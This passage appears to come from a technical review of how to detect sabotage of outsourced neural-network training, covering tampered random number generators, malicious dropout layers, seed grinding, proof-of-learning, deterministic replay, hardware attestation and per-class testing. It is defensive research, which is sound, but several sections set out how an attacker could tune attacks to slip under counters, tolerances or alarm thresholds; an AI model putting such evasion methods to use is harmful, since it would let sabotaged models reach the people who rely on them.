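The survey also found that developers rarely test whether their random numbers follow the right distribution. Most of the built-in tests check only that the same seed gives the same output, or that the values fall within the right limits. TensorFlow has a statistical test for two distributions, but it runs only when TensorFlow is used with Keras. JAX Privacy has a statistical test for normally distributed noise. PyTorch has one for a module that, according to Prabhu and colleagues, no machine-learning function uses. They know of no framework among the 13 whose developers run its generators through a full suite of statistical tests.

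### How RNGGuard works

Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard so that users wouldn't have to wait for every library's developers to fix these problems. They applied it to PyTorch.

RNGGuard first analyses the source code. It starts from seven basic PyTorch functions that draw random numbers, and uses the code-search tool CodeQL to find every function that relies on them, directly or indirectly. It then checks that each one calls the right basic function with the right settings and a safe seed. For example, code meant to draw a network's starting weights from a normal distribution must call a function that samples from that distribution.

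The second stage takes place during training. The user imports RNGGuard before any other library, and it replaces the basic functions with its own versions, since Python lets a program replace functions in memory while it runs. In static mode, these versions supply safe seeds and use a cryptographically secure generator when training needs one for privacy. In dynamic mode, RNGGuard also tests the numbers in batches of 100, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous values and the chi-squared test for whole numbers. It warns the user if a sound generator would produce a sample at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

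A sound generator will therefore trigger a warning about once in 100 tests, so the user has to look at how often warnings occur. Tests on such small samples also miss moderate biases. With 100 numbers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a warning only if the share of numbers below some value is off by at least about 16 percentage points. If 60% instead of 50% of the numbers fell below 0.5, most tests would still pass.

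A more skilful attacker can also design a generator to pass the tests. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times to estimate how far a model's prediction can be trusted. Their tampered generator supplied the wrong noise, yet passed NIST's suite of randomness tests at its default settings.

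### What RNGGuard costs

Prabhu and colleagues timed one epoch of training a small network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10, with and without differential privacy. Differential privacy adds noise to the gradients so that the model reveals little about any single example. The noise requires many more random numbers.

| Setting | Ordinary training | Training with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| No RNGGuard | 15 s | 55 s |
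| Static mode | 22 s | about 64 s |
| Dynamic mode, training waits for each test | 132 s | 571 s |
| Dynamic mode, tests run alongside training | not reported | 374 s |
| The same, testing every tenth sequence | not reported | 108 s |

The 64 seconds follow from a reported overhead of 16.5%. For dynamic mode with differential privacy, the paper also reports an overhead of 650%, which would imply about 410 seconds instead of 571.

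Static mode is fast enough for everyday use. Testing every number makes training roughly nine or ten times slower, which few owners would accept, but testing a tenth of the sequences only about doubles the training time. The slowdown would probably be smaller for a large network, where the arithmetic takes up more of each step.

There is less evidence that RNGGuard catches attacks. Prabhu and colleagues tested it against one attack, in which a tampered function returned uniformly distributed starting weights instead of normally distributed ones. The source-code analysis and the runtime test both caught it. Neither is likely to catch the attack by Grosse and colleagues, which rearranges the starting weights.

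### A dropout layer that ignores its random numbers

RNGGuard would not stop a min activation attack in which the dropout layer draws one number per unit from a sound random number generator, ignores the numbers and drops the largest activations instead. Its source-code analysis would find a call to a proper random function, and its runtime tests would find nothing wrong with the numbers.

A stricter analysis could flag random numbers that a function requests but never uses. But sample dropping and neuron separation do use random numbers, because they fill the rest of their quota with ordinary dropout. To recognise those attacks in the source code, someone would have to understand what the rest of the function does.

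Prabhu and colleagues argue that once RNGGuard protects the basic functions, everything built on them has the same guarantees, but this is true only of code that uses the random numbers as intended.

RNGGuard may not protect dropout in its published form. The seven functions it covers draw normal values, uniform values, whole numbers and permutations. PyTorch's standard dropout normally makes its keep-or-drop draws in compiled code, where replacing a Python function has no effect. The tool also runs inside the training program, where a dishonest cloud provider could remove it, so it is better suited to fixing careless defaults than to stopping someone who controls the machine.

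### Signing the random numbers

Yuan and colleagues propose two ways to prevent or detect their attacks. One is to run the random number generator in protected hardware, such as the enclaves that appeared in the attack on asynchronous training. The hardware would sign each set of numbers with a key that never leaves it, and the training framework would check the signature before using the numbers.

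This proposal assumes that nobody has modified the framework. But the custom dropout layer that Yuan and colleagues used in their experiments could accept correctly signed numbers and still drop whichever units the attacker chose. The signatures would stop only an attacker who corrupts the generator alone.

Moving the whole dropout operator into the protected hardware would close this gap, but the activations would then have to move in and out of that hardware at every step. This would transfer about 262 KB each way for a batch of 128 examples and a layer of 512 neurons, but about 16 GB each way for a layer of 4,096 neurons in a language model that processes a million tokens per batch.

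### Random numbers that carry a proof

Their other proposal uses verifiable random functions, which Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues (2023) specified in *RFC 9381 on Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*. The holder of a secret key feeds in an input and gets a random-looking number and a proof. Anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to check that the number is the correct output for that input.

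For dropout, the trainer could fix a key before training and use inputs such as "model 7, step 1,204, layer 3". Each output would seed one mask. According to *RFC 9381*, it should be infeasible to find valid proofs of two different outputs for the same key and input, so the trainer can't draw a different mask if it dislikes the first.

The key holder may still be able to cheat when creating the key. In *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues explain that the original definition guarantees random-looking outputs only if the key was generated honestly. One of their attacks works on functions whose key contains a list of secret numbers, one for each bit of the input. The function multiplies the numbers whose corresponding input bits are 1. A dishonest key holder chooses α, α², α³ and so on, so the product depends only on the sum of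 the selected positions. With 128 input bits, that sum lies between 0 and 8,256, so there are at most 8,257 possible outputs. The key holder can compute all of them before training starts.

This attack doesn't apply to either of the two functions that Yuan and colleagues cite, but Carnemolla and colleagues use another method to show that both fail even the weakest definition of an unbiasable function. Hashing the output removes the bias if the hash function behaves like a random one. The owner could also avoid the problem by generating the key herself.

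She doesn't need a verifiable random function if she is allowed to know the masks. She can send the trainer a seed from which both of them compute every mask. If they don't trust each other to choose the seed, they can take it from a public source. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a proposal to use NIST's randomness beacon, which publishes 512 random bits every minute. The beacon is too slow to supply the masks directly, since a mask for 128 examples and 512 neurons, with one bit per neuron for each example, would take 128 minutes, but it is more than enough for a seed.

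All of these methods establish which mask the trainer should have used, but not that the trainer used it. Lee and colleagues point this out about verifiable random functions, and they designed Verifiable Dropout to establish that the trainer used the correct mask.

### Proving that dropout used the right mask

Verifiable Dropout computes the seed from the model's name, the training step, the batch, the layer and a fresh number from the verifier. The trainer signs a hash of these and hashes the signature. It then expands the result into a stream of 32-bit numbers, one for each unit, and keeps a unit if its number is at least r × 2³², where r is the dropout rate.

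The trainer also repeats the dropout operation in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program and produces a receipt proving that the program ran as written, without revealing its private data. The receipt contains hashes of the mask and the layer's output. A verifier can use the receipt to check the operation without seeing the activations.

Lee and colleagues tried changing the seed, the dropout rate or the claimed activations, and the checks caught all three kinds of tampering. But producing a receipt takes roughly ten seconds or more even for layers with only 128 to 2,048 activations per batch, and larger layers take longer. The CIFAR-10 model that Yuan and colleagues attacked trained for about 4,200 steps, so receipts at ten seconds per step would add almost 12 hours. A layer of 512 neurons would take longer because it has 65,536 activations per batch.

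Lee and colleagues suggest proving only a random selection of steps. This should work well against neuron separation, because the attacker has to drop the separated neurons in practically every batch. If an attack affected only 1% of the steps, the owner would need to check about 300 steps for a 95% chance of finding at least one affected step. The owner should choose which steps to check after the trainer has committed to its masks. Otherwise, the trainer could use the correct masks only on steps it expects to be checked. In the experiments, making these commitments by computing the masks and recording their hashes, without a proof, added only a modest delay.

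Even with a receipt for every step, a trainer could still cheat. The virtual machine works on a copy of the activations, rounded to whole numbers, while training continues with the original values. The receipt proves only that the trainer applied the right mask to the copy, so a dishonest trainer could produce it and still pass differently masked activations to the next layer. To rule this out, the proof would have to link the copy to the rest of the training step.

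### Is it really too expensive to trace the masks?

Yuan and colleagues' claim that recording every mask is impractical seems wrong for the experiments they ran. A mask needs only one bit per unit, so a mask for 128 examples and 512 neurons takes up 8 KB. All the masks from 12 epochs on CIFAR-10 would take up about 35 MB, less than a fifth of the size of the images.

The paper's opening example also undermines the claim. Its imaginary data scientist already logs the inputs and outputs of the core operations, and those logs are far larger than the dropout masks. If they include the dropout layer, she can read most of the mask from them, since any unit with a non-zero input and a zero output was dropped.

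The objection is more reasonable for large models. In the language-model example with a million tokens per batch and 4,096 neurons, a single mask would take up about 500 MB. But an owner doesn't have to keep the masks, because a few running totals would be enough to expose the published attacks.

The tests below are inferences from how the attacks work. They don't come from any of the papers, and nobody seems to have tried them on an attacked model.

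Neuron separation is the easiest attack to detect. At r = 0.5, the chance that normal dropout removes a given neuron for all 128 examples of a batch is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. Under the attack, this happens to about 51 of 512 neurons in nearly every batch. The owner needs one counter per neuron, reset after each batch. Even if she checked every neuron at every step of the run, about two million checks, she would almost never get a false alarm.

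Sample dropping leaves empty rows instead. The chance that honest dropout removes all 512 neurons for a given example is 2⁻⁵¹², so a single empty row is enough evidence of tampering, even if the owner doesn't know the example's label.

Min activation's masks can have normal-looking rows and columns, but they depend on the size of the activations. To check for this dependence, the owner can divide the sum of the layer's outputs by the sum of its inputs. Because dropout doubles the values it keeps, this ratio should stay close to 1. With typical ReLU activations, it would vary by less than 1% from batch to batch.

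| Attack | What to measure in each batch | Honest dropout | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron separation | Examples for which each neuron is dropped, out of 128 | 64, give or take 6 | 128 for about 51 neurons |
| Sample dropping | Neurons dropped for each example, out of 512 | 256, give or take 11 | 512 for each target example |
| Min activation | Sum of outputs divided by sum of inputs | About 1 | 4.0/7.5 = 0.53 in the example with four images, and probably near 0 with ReLU |

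The figures after "give or take" are standard deviations.

These totals would also be enough to refute the excuse that ordinary dropout picked the same neurons by chance, even without saved masks.

### Who does the counting

If the dropout code has been tampered with, its own count of zeros may be false. If the attacker controls only that code, the owner can compare the layer's inputs and outputs with a few lines of her own code. The comparison should exclude inputs that are already zero, because they come out as zero whether or not dropout removed them. With ReLU, this might leave about 64 usable examples per neuron in a batch. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the chance that untampered dropout would remove a given neuron in all 64 is only 2⁻⁶⁴.

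A cloud provider or a rogue employee with full access could falsify the totals, or send the owner random masks that the training run never used. The owner would need the counting to happen somewhere they can't interfere, or proof that the training run used the reported masks. The counters are therefore mainly a defence against malicious packages.

### How an attacker could adapt

An attacker who knew about the counters could try to evade them by dropping the target's neurons or examples less consistently, but the counters would still catch the milder attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested. When they dropped only 70% of the units in each target example, the rows for those examples would have averaged 358 zeros out of 512, which is nine standard deviations above the expected number. Separating 5% of the neurons instead of 10% would still leave about 26 neurons that dropout removed for every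 example in almost every batch.

An attack that looks normal in every batch can still be detected over a whole run. Suppose dropout removes one neuron 51% of the time instead of 50%. The bias would be undetectable in a batch of 128, but over the 540,000 examples in 12 epochs, the neuron would be removed about 15 standard deviations more often than expected. An alarm set at five standard deviations would catch any neuron whose rate was off by more than about a third of a percentage point. A bias small enough to avoid the alarm would hardly change how the neuron trains.

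The attacker could hide this better by keeping each neuron's overall dropout rate at exactly 50% but varying the rate by class. If airplanes are a tenth of the data, the attacker could always keep the chosen neurons for airplanes and drop them 55.6% of the time for everything else. The attacker could also adjust the other neurons so that each row has a normal number of zeros.

The owner would then need a separate counter for every combination of neuron and class, or 5,120 counters for 512 neurons and ten classes. The counters would reveal the attack within one epoch, because none of the 4,500 airplanes would lose the chosen neurons. But she would need the labels as well as the masks, and an attacker could respond by favouring a group that has no label of its own, such as airplanes photographed at night. It's unclear how much harm such an attack could do. The chosen neurons would still learn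 from nearly half of the other images, which would correct much of the bias that makes neuron separation work.

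## Checking a training run by repeating or proving it

Counting dropped neurons can expose tampering with dropout, but it wouldn't reveal sorted batches, rearranged starting weights or noise added to the gradients. An owner could check the whole computation to cover all of these. There are four main ways to do it.

| Method | How it works | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating sampled steps | The trainer saves the model along the way, and the owner reruns parts of the training | Her own copy of the software |
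| Comparing two trainers | Two companies run the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement | At least one of the companies |
| Cryptographic proof | The trainer attaches a mathematical proof to each step | The cryptography |
| Protected hardware | A chip signs a record of the software it loaded | The chip's maker |

Each method checks the run against an agreed program. If that program already contains a malicious dropout package, an exact repeat will reproduce the sabotage and the run will pass. The owner should therefore get the software for her checks from a separate, clean source.

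### Repeating steps from saved copies

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a log of the run. The log holds copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, the training settings, a list of the examples in each batch, and hashes of those examples. The owner then checks it in four steps:

1. She tests whether each layer's starting weights follow the distribution that the trainer claims.
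2. She measures how far the weights moved between saved copies and picks the intervals with the largest moves.
3. She loads the weights from the start of each chosen interval and trains on the listed batches.
4. She accepts the interval if her weights end up within a tolerance, δ, of the next saved copy.

Jia and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, which they trained on small images for 200 epochs of 390 steps. If the trainer saves the weights every 39 steps and the owner repeats one of the ten intervals in each epoch, she redoes a tenth of the training.

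The method mainly targets someone who steals a model and forges a log to claim credit for training it. A saboteur who really does the training is harder to catch, because the owner takes the batches from the saboteur's own log. If the saboteur sorted the examples by loss, the log lists them in that order, and the repeat matches. Rearranged starting weights also pass, because step 1 uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which ignores the position of each weight. Malicious dropout masks would pass too if the owner took them from the saboteur. The owner can close these gaps by computing the batches, starting weights and masks herself from an agreed seed.

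Checking the steps that change the model most makes sense against forgers, whose shortcuts tend to leave big jumps between saved copies. Sabotage need not leave such jumps. Blanking all the airplanes, for example, removes gradients rather than adding large ones. An owner worried about sabotage would do better to check steps picked at random.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge logs that pass the check, and the method's inventors later co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* describes a set of checks that together caught all the attacks known by 2023. One requires the trainer to commit to a random seed in advance. Another tests whether the model fits the examples it has just trained on better than others, as models briefly do. This second check might also expose sample dropping, since the model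 wouldn't show that brief improvement on examples whose activations the attacker had blanked, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### How many steps to check

In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan and colleagues trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, which gives 352 steps per epoch and 4,224 steps in 12 epochs. Suppose the owner picks 100 of these steps at random and can tell for certain whether each one is correct.

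A verifier who checks 100 of the 4,224 training steps at random has a 2.4% chance of finding a single altered step. If the attacker tampered with every step of one epoch, each check has a 1 in 12 chance of landing on an altered step, and the chance that all 100 checks miss is about (11/12)^100, or one in 6,000.

| Altered steps | Chance that 100 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
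|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4,013 |
| 10 | 21% | about 1,090 |
| 352 (one epoch) | 99.98% | 35 |

Repeating randomly chosen training steps would work well against most of the published attacks, because they affect many steps. Neuron separation affects practically every batch, and the gradient noise in the AiSPY experiments continued for many epochs. In the attack on asynchronous training, however, a paused worker can damage the model with a few updates at the end, so the owner should always repeat the last steps as well as a random selection.

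The person checking the run also has to keep secret which steps she will repeat until the trainer has handed over the log. If only one step was altered, her chance of finding it equals the share of the run she repeats, so being nearly certain of finding it takes almost as much computation as training the model again.

### Rounding differences and the room they leave

These odds assume that an honest repeat gives exactly the same weights. It usually doesn't, because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101.

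Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the number of chips sharing the work. Chips also round differently inside a matrix multiplication, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, so results may differ even when the order is fixed.

Tiny differences between a training run and its repeat grow as training continues. When Jia and colleagues repeated a whole CIFAR-10 run with the same starting weights and batches, the two sets of final weights were 96% as far apart as those of two independently trained models. PyTorch's deterministic mode reduced this to 57%, but it slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and didn't help with ResNet-50. Repeating the run one step at a time gave a difference of only about 0.1%.

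The tolerance δ has to be larger than these differences between honest runs, so an attacker can make changes smaller than δ without being detected. Jia and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting δ to the average length of a few weight updates. An attacker could then alter one step in an interval by nearly the length of a typical update, as long as the later steps didn't magnify the change.

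Small deviations can add up even under a strict tolerance, because each check restarts from the trainer's saved weights. Suppose the trainer saves the weights at every step and the owner allows a difference of 0.1% of the distance between two independent models. An attacker could push the weights by that amount in the same direction at each of the 78,000 steps, for a total of 78 times that distance. Ordinary gradients would undo some of this drift, but the check itself would place no useful limit on it.

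The problem is worse in the 4-bit number formats that developers have begun to use to save money. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a language model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many predicted tokens in a 4-bit format as in a common 16-bit one.

### Training that repeats exactly

If every honest repeat gives identical weights, the owner can set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes. On a single, unchanged system, making repeats identical can slow training only slightly. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported slowdown of 2% for one large training system. But an owner often has different hardware from her trainer, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. The same paper describes DeepSeek-V4's training software as deterministic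 from end to end, so exact repetition is no longer limited to small experiments.

The largest run built for outside checking is Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. The company Gensyn trained it on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for about 28 days (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Gensyn's software library, RepOps, carries out every sum in the same order on every chip. It computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work. The order of the training text doesn't depend on the number of GPUs either.

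Anyone can replay a training step on a single ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash. One step took the cluster about 28 seconds and would take a single H100 roughly 20 minutes. Replaying all 80,957 steps would take one H100 more than three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to certify a few steps each. A hundred random checks would have only a 0.12% chance of finding a single altered step.

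Making training exactly repeatable slowed it by a factor of 5.2 to 6.8 compared with ordinary PyTorch, not counting about 6 seconds per step to hash the model. Open-1B didn't use dropout, the operator that Yuan and colleagues attacked, so the project hasn't tested the approach on it, although auditors could compute dropout masks from the seed in the same way.

Rhyner and colleagues found an approach for 4-bit training that takes less computation. In the three-digit example, a computer that kept four digits would get 100.8 in either order. Numbers in the 4-bit format are so short that the chip's normal 32-bit sums had enough digits for 99.2% of the matrix results in their test. Their software, CertiSum, confirms which results are exact and recomputes the others more carefully.

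It produced identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips when training a model with 8 billion weights, though the test was short, at 200 steps. Steps were 12% to 61% slower than in ordinary 4-bit training with larger inputs, and up to 77% slower with smaller ones. This slowdown is far smaller than Open-1B's.

### Letting two trainers check each other

An owner who can't repeat even a few training steps of a large model could hire two companies to run the same job. She accepts the model if their final hashes match; otherwise, she needs to find out who is wrong without redoing the work.

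*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this by narrowing down where the two trainers' runs first differ. In the 4,224-step example, each trainer could save a hash at 20 evenly spaced points, about 211 steps apart. The referee, who can be the owner, finds the first pair of hashes that differ. Both trainers rerun the 211 steps before that point and report 20 more hashes, which narrows the search to about 11 steps. One more round identifies a single step. In total, each trainer repeats about 5% of the original training.

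The trainers then report hashes for the inputs and outputs of every operator in that step. If one trainer used a malicious dropout mask, the first difference appears at the dropout layer, where the inputs match but the outputs don't. The referee recomputes only that operator, using the agreed seed, and sees which trainer was wrong.

The method works as long as one trainer is honest, but both have to use software that gives exactly reproducible results. With an early version of RepOps, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 GPU, so two such runs take as much GPU time as 3.3 ordinary ones. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights using LoRA took 126% longer, so two runs take as much GPU time as 4.5 ordinary ones. Those tests used one GPU at a time and measured the speed of the operators, not of a full dispute.

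Arun and colleagues warn that the two trainers mustn't collude or share a point of failure, such as a data centre. A shared software package is just as dangerous. Because the min activation attack involves no random choice, two honest companies that installed the same malicious dropout layer would produce the same ruined model, and there would be no dispute to resolve.

A trusted auditor can instead repeat the whole run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer computes with extra digits and records which way it rounded the close cases, so that an auditor with a different GPU can round them the same way. Arun and colleagues report that this makes training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and produces 18 MB of rounding records per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

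### Proving every step

A cryptographic proof lets the owner check a training run without repeating it or trusting any trainer. The trainer commits to the data and weights, then computes a short proof that each new set of weights follows from the last one according to the agreed rules. Forging a proof for a wrong result should be practically impossible.

A system called Kaizen chains the proofs together. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that the proof for each step also confirms that the previous step's proof was valid, so the owner needs to check only the last one. The length of that proof doesn't grow with the number of steps. But *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) reports that each step takes about 15 minutes to prove for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that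 rate, proving a run of 4,224 steps would take 44 days, while the run itself normally takes minutes.

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) saves time by proving different layers and training steps together instead of one after another. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that zkDL can prove a forward and backward pass of a network with 10 million weights within tens of seconds.

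Open-1B has about 160 times as many weights as that network. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much compute as the computation it verifies. Even if Open-1B had trained at ordinary PyTorch speed, using about 0.7 GPU-years, proving the run would take about 7,000 GPU-years. For now, proofs are realistic only for small models or for a few selected steps.

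A trainer can prove that certain weights result from certain batches without having drawn those batches at random. So the agreed rules have to specify how the program derives its starting weights, batches and dropout masks from the seed.

### Hardware that reports what it loaded

Protected hardware checks the program instead of its results, through a procedure called attestation. When the machine starts, a secure processor computes a hash of the software being loaded and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the chip's maker. On a protected virtual machine, the hash covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the initial files and the programs (*C8s*, 2026). The owner compares this hash with the one she expects before she sends any data.

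Such protection used to cover only ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can now join the protected area. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU signs a report identifying its firmware and driver. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) adds that one protected machine can use several GPUs, so the size of model that can be trained depends mainly on how many GPUs the trainer has.

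The model trains only once, so this method should add much less overhead than the others. Part of the overhead comes from encrypting the machine's memory and, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, the links between its processors.

Attestation can stop a cloud provider from swapping the dropout code after the owner has approved it, but it doesn't establish that the approved code is harmless. The hash also covers only what the machine loads at the start, so a program that downloads packages later could bring in code that the owner never checked. The provider also still decides when the protected machine gets processor time, which might allow attacks that delay a worker.

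*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the owner also has to rent data-centre chips and trust the manufacturer's system of keys. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise for older GPUs. A protected area on the main processor generates the random numbers and updates the weights, while an unprotected GPU computes the gradients. The protected area then repeats a random sample of the GPU's work, so the odds for sampled checks apply here too.

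### An honest run with a chosen seed

A trainer can pass all of these checks and still cheat by choosing the seed. The trainer runs the agreed program correctly with many seeds, measures how well each finished model recognises apples, and returns the worst one. Every step of that run is genuine, so a repeat will match, a second trainer with the same seed will get the same weights, and both a proof and an attestation will be valid.

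The damage an attacker can do by choosing a seed depends on how much honest runs vary. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, normal precision for apples averaged 81.7%. If precision followed a normal distribution across runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the worst of 10 runs would average about 75.5%, the worst of 100 about 71.7%, and the worst of 1,000 about 68.7%. Part of the difference would come from luck with the test images and would disappear on new ones. Neuron separation lowered precision to 47.1%, so choosing a seed is a much weaker attack, and each further point of damage requires many more runs.

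Trying many seeds takes less compute if the trainer can choose a new seed for each epoch. Ganesh and colleagues found that the last batches have the most influence on how a model treats different groups. A trainer could therefore run 11 epochs once and try 100 different seeds for the twelfth. That takes 111 epochs, compared with 1,200 for 100 complete runs. Requiring a single seed for the whole run removes this shortcut.

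Open-1B uses one seed, 42, which its developers chose themselves. They are unlikely to have found it by trying many seeds, because 42 is a common choice among programmers and each further attempt would have taken the cluster another month. Neither reason applies to a small model with an odd-looking seed.

The owner should choose the random seed, alone or jointly with the trainer, after the code and data are final. If the trainer learns the seed while it can still change the program, it can try many harmless-looking variations, such as a slightly different batch size, and keep the one with the worst result.

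Knowing the seed early is even more useful to someone who prepares the dataset. The seed determines how the program will shuffle the files, so an attacker could arrange authentic files so that a correct shuffle sorts them. If the program shuffles differently each epoch, one arrangement can control only one epoch, but the attacker could choose the last epoch.

The two sides can choose a seed fairly like this:

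1. They agree on hashes of the code, the data in their exact order, and all the settings.
2. Each side picks a long random number and sends the other its hash.
3. Once both have the other's hash, they reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
4. They add the two numbers and use the result as the seed for the whole run.

Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number would not match its hash. A public source of random numbers would also work, if both sides agree in step 1 on which future value to use.

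The trainer could still run the job, dislike the result, claim that the machines had crashed and ask for a new seed. The owner should insist on restarting with the original seed. Open-1B's developers restarted their run six times because of engineering problems. Each time they continued from a saved copy with the same seed, and they confirmed that the repeated steps gave the same hashes as before.

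## Finding the damage by testing the finished model

An owner who can't check how a provider trained her model can still test the finished model. The number of labelled examples she needs depends on the size of the damage and on how well she knows what an honestly trained model would score.

### Averages hide damage to one class

In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, neuron separation lowered precision for apples from 81.7% to 47.1% while overall accuracy held steady. The owner has to check precision for each class separately, because the average over all classes would hardly reveal the damage. A fall of 34.6 points in one of 100 classes lowers the average by 0.35 points, which is less than the average's uncertainty of roughly half a point with about 100 test images per class.

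Testing each class separately can still miss damage to part of a class. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (2024) describes a search for weak spots in an unsabotaged model trained on CIFAR-100's broader categories. In the "fruit and vegetables" category, the model did badly on pears and mushrooms but well on apples. Each category contains five kinds of object, so a 35-point drop in recall on one kind lowers the category's recall by only 7 points.

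### How much of a score is luck?

A test set is a sample, so the score on it differs somewhat from the score the model would get on all possible images. The typical size of that difference is the standard error. For a score p measured on n cases, it is

√(p × (1 − p)/n).

Recall of 80% on 100 apples therefore has a standard error of 4 points. For precision, n is the number of times the model predicted the class. The attacked model predicted "apple" about 208 times, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so its precision was about ten standard errors below normal. An owner who knew what precision to expect for apples would very likely notice. On CIFAR-10, the drop in precision was about 16 standard errors. On MNIST, it was only 2.3 points, but that is still between three and four standard errors.

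Testing many classes at once produces false alarms. Suppose the owner investigates any class whose score would be that low by chance at most 5% of the time. With 100 undamaged classes, the owner would investigate about five. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the owner investigates a class only if its score would be that low by chance at most 0.05% of the time.

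The table shows how far recall has to fall from an expected 80% before the owner can raise an alarm.

| Test images of the class | Standard error | Alarm level, one class tested | Alarm level, 100 classes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 78% | 76% |

A rare class with only ten test images could lose more than half its recall without setting off the corrected alarm. An attacker who knew the size of the test set could also aim for damage just below the level that sets it off.

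The owner can partly solve this problem by collecting more examples of the classes that matter most to her. Precision is fairly easy to measure, because she can run the model on unlabelled photographs and have people check only the ones it calls apples. To measure recall, she needs photographs of apples that include ones the model missed, and these are harder to find when apples are rare.

### How much honest runs differ

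The standard error reflects only the variation from the choice of test images. Even without sabotage, training runs with different seeds produce different models, so the owner also needs to know how much those models' scores usually differ.

When the same network is trained repeatedly, differences in overall accuracy between runs mostly don't mean that one model is better than another. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each, and accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. He then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

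The runs differed mainly on borderline images, and an error on one image said almost nothing about errors on others. In that case the standard deviation between runs is

(1/n) × √(Σ e_i × (1 − e_i)),

where e_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong. Suppose that out of 100 apples, every run recognises the same 70 and misses the same 10, and the other 20 are toss-ups. Average recall is 80%, and it varies between runs by only √(20 × 0.25)/100, or 2.2 points.

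If a class fails the test, the owner can test it again on fresh images. A class that failed by chance should mostly recover, while a sabotaged class should not. In this second round, she needs to correct for multiple tests only across the few classes she retests.

Jordan measured whole models, though, and his result doesn't hold for short training. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, but independent errors would produce only 0.22, so some of those models really were worse than others. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, found the same pattern with 100 seeds. The gap between the best and worst ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 was 11.0 points after 10 epochs but 1.2 after 200. The models that Yuan and colleagues attacked trained for 5 to 20 epochs.

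Accuracy on a single class varies more between training runs than overall accuracy does. In *Fair Comparison*, Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues (2021) trained ten identical networks on each of several collections of similar-looking objects. The standard deviation of per-class accuracy (the same as recall) across the ten networks averaged 4.0 points for 200 kinds of birds and 2.6 points for 196 kinds of cars. In a larger bird collection, two networks trained without sabotage differed by 35 points on the same class. Accuracy tended to be lower and less consistent for classes with few training images.

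Pham, Qian and colleagues report an even larger gap in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. Sixteen training runs on CIFAR-100 started from the same seed and differed only because of rounding and parallel processing, yet recall for the camel class ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%.

The test contained only 21 camels, so the gap comes to 11 images and is weak evidence that honest training could explain almost any result. Pham and colleagues argue that small samples aren't the cause, because the other classes had about as many images. But small samples could make every class noisy, and camels were the most extreme of 100 classes across 11 combinations of software versions. The standard deviation for camels was 16.3 points. If borderline images caused this variation, the standard deviation would shrink to about 7.5 points with 100 test images, and the loss of precision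 for apples would still be more than four times that. On CIFAR-10, where the test sets had about 250 images per class, the most variable class had a standard deviation of about 3 points.

None of these studies measured how much a class's precision varies, and Yuan and colleagues don't report it for their normal runs. Benchmarks may also understate how much results vary in training without an attack. In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (2021), changing the training settings shifted recall for CIFAR-10 classes by a few points, but shifted results for subgroups in a chest X-ray model by tens of points.

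### Getting a baseline from trusted runs

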